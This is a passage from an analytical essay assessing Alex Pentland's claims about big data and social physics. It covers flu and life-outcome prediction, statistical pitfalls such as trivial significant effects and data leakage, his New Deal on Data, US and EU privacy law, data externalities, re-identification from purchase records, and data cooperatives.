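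Google Flu Trends, which estimated the prevalence of flu from web searches, is often cited as a warning about Big Data. Pentland excludes searches from his definition, so its failure does not refute him, but phone records could fail in the same way. In *Improving Public Health and Medicine by use of Reality Mining*, Pentland, Lazer and colleagues had welcomed the system's speed but warned that news coverage could distort its estimates. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that it had overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. The method was also flawed, because Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, and with so many candidates, some match by accident. The original version partly tracked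 winter rather than flu, so it missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came out of season. Combining the searches with official figures a few weeks old worked better than using either alone.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested phone data on a far larger scale. Google and other companies published regional totals of how much people had cut their travel, which governments could use to see whether people were staying at home, but not who was ill. Contact-tracing apps came closer to what Pentland had described. About 16.5 million people regularly used the one in England and Wales in late 2020, and Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2021) that it had prevented about 284,000 or 594,000 cases by the end of that year, depending on the method. However, the app relied on positive tests to identify infected people and did not detect infection from their behaviour. Infections still rose steeply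 that December, so Pentland's claim about flu that "if you can see it, you can stop it" was too simple.

### Life outcomes

Pentland also claims more broadly that the breadcrumbs tell "the story of your life". Social scientists have tested how well people's lives can be predicted, though mostly with other kinds of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, such as school grades, from surveys that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), all 160 models they submitted performed poorly. The best were only modestly better than a simple formula with four variables.

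Poor prediction extended beyond the six outcomes the organisers had chosen. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same surveys to predict 484 outcomes, from household income to how often a teenager ate breakfast, training up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the easiest ones, the elaborate models usually did little better than a very simple one.

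A defender of Pentland could reply that a few thousand families are too few, and that surveys record what people say, while Pentland wants to know what they do. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both points. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues ran a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey of 1,382 people. A smaller group also used government registers covering about 6 million people, including their incomes, homes, families and social networks.

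Sivak and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who do have a child, and has a maximum of 1. The best model using the registers scored 0.59, and the best using the survey scored 0.76. Part of the gap arose because births were more common in the survey group, and when they corrected for this, the survey score fell to 0.63. But the register model still made larger errors when they tested both models on the same people. More records would hardly have helped, since the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people.

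The survey's advantage seems to have come from asking people whether they intended to have a child. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64, and most of the models submitted for the survey did no better. This counts against Pentland's preference for behaviour over words, at least for events that people plan and that are up to three years away. The registers contained no phone locations or card payments, which might have revealed more, such as a couple looking at larger flats. But chance in conception and pregnancy limits what any records could reveal. Sivak and colleagues simulated this and estimated that chance alone would keep the registers' score below about 0.88 to 0.96.

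### Has the scientific method stopped working?

Pentland's claim that the scientific method "no longer works" runs together trivial effects, correlations with no known cause, and overfitting, which have different remedies.

Trivial effects pass a significance test because it asks only whether an effect is distinguishable from zero. For a correlation r among n people, the test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

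and researchers usually call a result significant if t is above about 2. Take a correlation of 0.01. With a thousand people, t is about 0.3, and nobody would report it. With a million people, t is about 10, which is overwhelming. Yet the share of the variation that the correlation explains is r², or 0.01 percent, in both cases.

The standard remedy is to report the size of the effect and the uncertainty of the estimate. With a million people, the 95 percent confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.008 to 0.012. With a thousand, it runs from about −0.05 to 0.07. The larger sample is more informative because it shows both that the connection exists and that it is too small to matter for most purposes. Researchers can also decide beforehand how large an effect would have to be to interest them. None of this requires a new scientific method, but people do have to stop treating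 "significant" as if it meant "important".

If researchers test 5,500 useless indicators at the usual 5% significance level, about 275 will look significant by luck. A stricter threshold removes most of these, but it won't remove a correlation that is too small to matter and has a t-statistic of 10.

Pentland's example of people who drive to work on Mondays and get more flu is about causation, and a larger sample would measure that connection more precisely but wouldn't explain it. For example, in *Predicting financial trouble using call data*, people who opened more credit cards were less likely to be in financial trouble, and the researchers took this as a sign that such people keep track of their cards and pay on time. But banks may also give more cards to people who already pay on time, in which case giving people more cards would not make them more reliable.

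Pentland's call for real-world experiments is right whenever somebody intends to change something. A city could find out whether driving less reduces flu by giving free bus passes to randomly chosen commuters. But a lender that only wants to rank applicants doesn't need to know why a pattern of phone use is associated with default, at least until applicants learn about the pattern and change how they use their phones. When an experiment is impossible, as with a revolution, researchers can look for chance events that affected some people and not others, though they have to make more assumptions.

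Experiments outside the laboratory were not new, however. Agricultural researchers had run randomised trials in fields since the 1920s, and doctors had run them on patients since the 1940s. The peer-reward experiment by Pentland's group was a conventional controlled trial. He wrote in his 2012 slides that governing with Big Data would require thousands of social science experiments. Running that many would bring back the problem of luck, because about 50 out of a thousand trials of policies that do nothing would show a significant effect.

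The trivial effects show up because there are so many people in the data, but overfitting has almost the opposite cause. A model overfits when it has too few cases for the number of patterns it can choose from. Google had an enormous number of search terms but only 1,152 data points to match them to. More cases usually reduce overfitting, so it's odd to present it as a result of having so much data.

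The basic remedy is to test a model on data that was not used to build it. But if a researcher tries thousands of models and reports the best test score, that score will partly reflect luck. Cantrell and colleagues therefore used one part of the data to train the models, another to choose among them, and a third to test the chosen one, and then rotated the parts. They also set aside half of the families until they had settled all their methods. Even careful testing on people from the same period can miss a change over time, as Björkegren and Grissen found when their model's score fell to 0.60.

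Pentland blames overfitting on a missing "dialogue" between human intuition and statistics. Björkegren and Grissen partly agreed with him, since they chose indicators with some intuitive link to repayment, hoping these would be more stable. But the model that deteriorated also used such indicators. The comparison within the same week, a statistical precaution, made the difference.

Pentland's figure of 70 to 80 percent is hard to assess because he doesn't say which papers it covers or what he counts as "probably wrong". The phrase could mean anything from a slightly inflated score to a method that doesn't work. The closest thing to a check is Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's work on data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is. The dormitory study may have had this problem. Its software analysed behaviour in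 two-day windows that overlapped by half, so if the researchers split the windows at random, some of the same days would have appeared in both training and testing.

In their 2023 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, and by 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These numbers show that the problem Pentland described is real and widespread. They can't confirm his percentage, because they count the papers found to have errors without giving the total number checked. The papers also come mostly from sciences that apply machine learning, such as medicine and political science, while Pentland was talking about the machine-learning literature itself.

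## Who would control the data, and what became of the New Deal on Data?

Even slightly better predictions of who will repay a loan are worth money to a lender, so companies have a reason to collect personal records whether or not social physics works. Pentland repeatedly revised his proposal for controlling those records, and the early version was the strictest.

### From ownership to a copy

In the 2009 chapter, Pentland applied three ownership rights from old English common law to data. People would have a right to possess their data. A company would hold it as a Swiss bank holds money, in an account the customer could empty at any time. People would also control how their data was used, so companies would have to ask first, explain the use in plain language and regularly remind people that they could leave. Finally, people could destroy their data or take it elsewhere.

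He then added a fourth principle, that policy should encourage the pooling of huge amounts of anonymous data for the common good, for example to detect outbreaks of disease. This is hard to reconcile with the other three. If people can withdraw their data at any time, the pool will have gaps, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. If a company has truly anonymized its records, it can no longer find Anna's to delete them. Pentland did not say which principle should take priority.

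In the 2011 paper on society's nervous system, Pentland narrowed the proposal. Companies need card numbers and home addresses to do business, so he let them keep internal records for legitimate operations and gave individuals the right to own "a copy of the data about them". He thought copies would be enough to create a market in personal data, but they protect people much less than ownership of the data itself would. If Anna takes her money out of a Swiss bank, the bank no longer has it, but if she takes a copy of her phone records, the phone company still knows where she has been. The 2011 paper also repeats the 2009 chapter's passage promising that unhappy customers could remove their data, but omits the words "All of it."

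This distinction is probably what Pentland had in mind when he told Edge that the rights were "not exactly the same as legal ownership". In *From Beavers to Smart Cars to Ivory Coast with Sandy Pentland*, Leach reports that by 2013 Pentland was describing two tiers, a freely available commons of anonymous data and a set of personal data stores from which people could share their records and later withdraw them. He called such designs "good, not perfect" and the existing situation "terrible".

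### The bargain with regulated companies

Regulated companies could gain from the New Deal. For example, a bank might be barred from using Anna's card records to sell her insurance. If it gave her control of the records and she agreed to receive offers, the bank could earn a commission. Pentland told Edge that this would get companies "out of the regulator's pocket" and give them "a white hat".

The bargain makes sense for a company that can't use its data without permission. Facebook and Google were already using theirs, so they would have given up control for very little in return. Pentland's proposal therefore had the best prospects where regulation already protected people.

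Pentland had business interests on the companies' side. He had helped found Sense Networks, and he thanked his colleagues there in the chapter that proposed the New Deal. Pentland (2013), *Why I’m calling for a New Deal on Data*, appeared on a blog run by Telefónica, with a note that he had recently become a board adviser to Telefónica Dynamic Insights, which sold analyses of phone data. These ties explain how he knew what executives would agree to, but they also gave him a reason to favour an arrangement that would let companies use more data. He mentions neither company in the conversation, though his Telefónica appointment came later.

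### What governments had proposed in 2012

Pentland told Edge that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's main privacy regulator, had put forward a "Consumer Data Bill of Rights". It was actually the Obama administration that put it forward, in February 2012, as the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. In the White House press release announcing it, *We Can't Wait*, the FTC chairman, Jon Leibowitz, appears only as a supporter. The mistake is understandable, because Leibowitz presented the plan alongside the Commerce Secretary, as the lawyers Cwalina and Mushahwar reported at the time. The FTC (2012) issued a separate report in March, which recommended best practices to companies and asked Congress to consider privacy legislation.

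The White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012) lists seven rights, including control over what companies collect, access to one's data in a usable format, and reasonable limits on collection, but it does not include ownership. Unless Congress legislated, the rights would bind only companies that chose to adopt a code of conduct. They also covered only commercial uses of data, not the government surveillance that worried Durusau.

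Pentland claimed too much when he said his own idea had "turned into" this bill of rights. The White House traced the rights to principles of fair information practice that the United States had pioneered in the 1970s, and the plan grew out of a Commerce Department review that began in 2010. Pentland's meetings at the World Economic Forum may have won the plan some support.

His account of Europe has a similar flaw. In January 2012 the EU's Justice Commissioner, Viviane Reding, called the protection of personal data "a fundamental right for all Europeans", as MediaLaws recorded, and Professional Security reported that she spoke on the subject from Davos. But Europeans already had this right. The European Commission (2012) said that the 1995 data protection directive had aimed to protect it, and that the Lisbon Treaty had since given it a new legal basis. The new step was a proposal to replace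 the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

### What became law

The American plan never became law. The administration published a draft bill three years later. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Obama Administration Consumer Privacy Bill Fails to Protect Consumers* called it "a serious setback for privacy", partly because the bill gave the FTC no power to write rules. Broader privacy bills failed in 2022 and 2024.

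House Republicans introduced another bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would let people have companies correct or delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need advance consent only for sensitive data, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Pentland had wanted it for all data. The bill would also override the privacy laws that 22 states had by then, including a Californian system that lets people delete their data from all data brokers in one step. At the hearing, the Republican congressman Cliff Bentz said he often scrolls past privacy policies and clicks "yes", and asked what real consent would look like.

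*Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes a privacy specialist who, by late September, considered the chance of a comprehensive law passing that year "vanishingly small". Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama had passed laws that take effect in 2027, and Vermont's follows in 2028, so Americans' rights still depend on the state they live in. Fourteen years after the conversation, Congress was also discussing something close to Pentland's bargain. *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a possible deal with banks that would give customers stronger rights over their financial data.

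Europe went much further. The Commission's proposal became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It lets people demand a copy of their data, have it deleted in many circumstances, and sometimes have it sent to another company in a machine-readable form. This last right, portability, covers data that people have provided, but not what a company has inferred from it, such as a credit score. That is a large gap from Pentland's point of view, because he valued the breadcrumbs for what analysts could infer from them.

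Such rights change little if few people use them. The most encouraging example is British banking, where the competition authority had to order the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other firms. The body that runs the scheme counted more than ten million users by July 2024. Many of them probably wanted a budgeting app or an easier way to pay, which fits Pentland's view that people will share data when they get something for it.

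### Why one person's refusal protects little

Control over one's own data is worth less if a company can learn the same things from other people's. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses how this affects a market in which people sell their data. Asu Ozdaglar, a co-author, had founded with Pentland the MIT centre he described to Edge.

In their model, a platform tries to estimate something about each user. They define the "leaked information" about a user as the amount by which other people's data and her own reduce the platform's mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between its estimate and the truth. A user will sell if the price covers the additional privacy she loses by selling:

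lowest acceptable price = value she puts on privacy × (leak if she sells − leak if she refuses)

Suppose a platform has two users, Anna and Ben, and full information about either is worth 1 to it. Ben values his privacy at 0.5 and Anna values hers at 2. If their traits are unrelated, the market works well. Ben sells his data for 0.5, and Anna keeps hers because the platform will not pay her 2.

Now suppose the correlation between their traits is 0.9. Ben's data alone removes 0.9², or 81 percent, of the platform's squared error about Anna. Refusing would protect only the other 19 percent, so she will sell for 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. Once she sells, Ben is in the same position and will accept 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.10. The platform pays less than 0.5 for information worth 2 to it, while Anna and Ben lose privacy they value at 2.5. Together, the three are worse off by 0.5 than if nobody had sold.

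Anna shares her data willingly, as Pentland expected people to. She accepts a low price even though she values her privacy at twice what the platform would gain. Her willingness shows only that refusing would not have helped her much. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. This is a difficulty for Pentland, who relied on competition to reward companies that respected their customers.

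In the model, a data market is efficient if nobody values privacy more than the platform values the information, though the platform takes most of the gain. Sharing can also help other people, for example by revealing a flu outbreak, and individuals may ignore that benefit just as they ignore the harm. Pentland thought the benefit deserved more attention than privacy did. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasted his view with that of the law professor Paul Ohm, who thought commentators had exaggerated the benefits of Big Data.

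A correlation of 0.9 is also far stronger than the evidence on loans or births suggests. If every pair of people in a crowd had a correlation of 0.3, one neighbour's data would remove only 9 percent of the squared error in a prediction about Anna, and data from any number of neighbours could remove at most 30 percent. Refusing to share her data would then protect her fairly well, but Pentland could not infer much about people from their crowd. His New Deal gives people who opt out less protection as his predictions become more accurate.

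Acemoglu and colleagues proposed that a trusted intermediary should transform each person's data so that it no longer correlates with anyone else's. That would protect Anna from Ben's decision, but it would also remove the connections between people that social physics is meant to study.

### How anonymous are the pooled records?

Pentland's fourth principle relied on anonymous data, but one of his studies showed how hard anonymity is to achieve. In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, Pentland and colleagues examined three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. The data contained no names or account numbers, but as the MIT Media Lab's *Unique in the Shopping Mall* explains, all purchases on a given card carried the same random number. Anyone who could match that number to a person could see all that person's other purchases.

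A rough calculation shows why it is easy to identify people from their purchases. The records covered 1.1 million people and 10,000 shops, so if everyone made one purchase a day, the average shop would see 110 of them each day. Someone who knows that Anna bought bread at a certain bakery on Monday has narrowed the search to about 110 people, and few of those will also have been at her dentist on Thursday. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four such points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 90 percent of people. Knowing the price of a purchase raised the risk of being identified by 22 percent on average. Making the places, times or prices less precise gave little protection.

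The study measured how often a few facts matched only one record. A snoop would still have to obtain those facts, but could get them from a colleague or a few receipts.

Two years earlier, in *What big data can do for the poor*, Pentland had been more reassuring about phone records from Ivory Coast, which the phone company Orange gave to more than 150 research organisations. He reported that several groups had looked for a way to re-identify people and found none. The two results are compatible, because Orange's data had been aggregated as well as anonymised, and researchers had to sign a contract that limited what they could do with it. These protections are much stronger than deleting names, but they suit some of Pentland's purposes better than others. Totals can't show who gave flu to whom, but they can help a planner choose bus routes, and IBM used the data to show how to shorten the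 average commute in Abidjan by 10 percent.

Aggregated data may also be dangerous for groups, because hiding individuals does not protect a town or an ethnic group from what the data suggest about it. Leach reports Pentland as saying that the Ivory Coast data showed which side had been right in the country's recent war, "which is going to cause problems".

Pentland, de Montjoye and others were meanwhile developing a different safeguard. People would keep their data on a secure server of their choice, and researchers would send it questions. The server would return only answers, such as average spending on petrol, and not the underlying records. Someone who asks enough narrow questions may still be able to piece those records together.

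### Did the information boundaries dissolve?

Pentland expected competition to dissolve organisations with "hard information boundaries". But Carr wrote in *Big data and the limits of social engineering*, a Rough Type version of his review of the 2014 book, that it was hard to imagine the internet companies giving up data so crucial to their profits and competitive advantage.

Carr has been right so far. Facebook, now Meta, increased its revenue from about $5 billion in 2012 to about $164 billion in 2024, and Google also grew much larger while keeping control of its data. A company that holds a lot of data can use it to improve its services, which attracts more users and brings in more data. Pentland had assumed instead that distributed systems would be more efficient. *Too Much Data* suggests another reason companies have kept control. If people will part with their data for almost nothing,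 a platform does not need to offer them control in return.

The best-known trial of the New Deal was in Trento, in northern Italy, where Pentland launched what he called an "open data city" with the local government, two phone companies, a research institute and his own Institute for Data Driven Design. In an article carried by BusinessDay, he described it as a pilot for the New Deal in which everyone had given informed consent. About 100 young families took part, according to Experientia's *Big Data and personal data for behavioral analysis and behavioral change*, and the researchers studied what they shared on their phones. In 2014, Berinato's *With Big Data Comes Big Responsibility* introduced the New Deal as "already working" there. A trial like this can test whether families understand the controls and which data they are willing to share, but not whether companies that offer such controls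 would beat Facebook, because the phone companies were partners in the project and nobody was competing for the families' business.

Personal data stores have not become widely used either. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, started Solid, an MIT project that lets people keep their data in "pods" and decide which apps may use it. Such stores are of little use until many services accept them, and services have little reason to accept them until many people have one.

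Governments have usually been the ones to force boundaries open, as with British banks. The EU's Digital Markets Act likewise requires the largest platforms to let users move their data out continuously. Pentland gave no date for his forecast, so it could still come true, but competition has opened boundaries far less than he expected.

### From individual control to cooperatives

In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Only about 270,000 people had installed the quiz app that collected it. Nearly all the others were exposed because a friend had agreed. Individual consent had failed much as one would expect from *Too Much Data*, except that the app collected the friends' data directly, so nobody had to infer it.

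During the pandemic, Pentland discussed the scandal in DDI's *Time to take back control of our data*, an interview for a data programme at the University of Edinburgh. He complained that people debating "evil surveillance" had forgotten the good that data could do, and he thought the pandemic had restored balance to the debate. As an example, he said his group had shown that many people in New York were catching Covid-19 in grocery shops, which then began taking orders outside.

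Pentland had become more cautious about tracking individuals. In 2012 he had wanted to follow flu from person to person, but now he said that South Korea's contact-tracing app would not work in most democracies, because it required few cases and universal use, and people would object on privacy grounds. He thought patients might let doctors check their phones to protect their friends, but he saw big national databases as a problem. For most purposes he recommended anonymous totals for each neighbourhood.

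He also said that the New Deal had "led to what became GDPR". Some of the officials he met may have taken ideas from him, but GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, and he did not propose the New Deal until 2007, according to DDI.

More importantly, Pentland revised his view of who should exercise control. He now argued that individuals lose out to large organisations and need data unions or cooperatives, as workers once needed labour unions. This answers part of the problem with individual consent. If Anna and Ben belonged to a cooperative that sold their data only as a package, it would ask for at least 2.5, the combined value they put on their privacy. The platform would pay no more than 2, so no sale would take place, which is the best outcome for the three of them overall.

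But the cooperative has to include the people its members' data reveals information about. If Ben joins and Anna doesn't, his cooperative can still sell information about her. Members would also have to accept decisions they disagreed with, since Ben would gladly have sold his data for 0.5. Pentland said in the conversation that "you, the individual, have to have the final say", but a cooperative can protect Anna only by limiting Ben's control over his own data.
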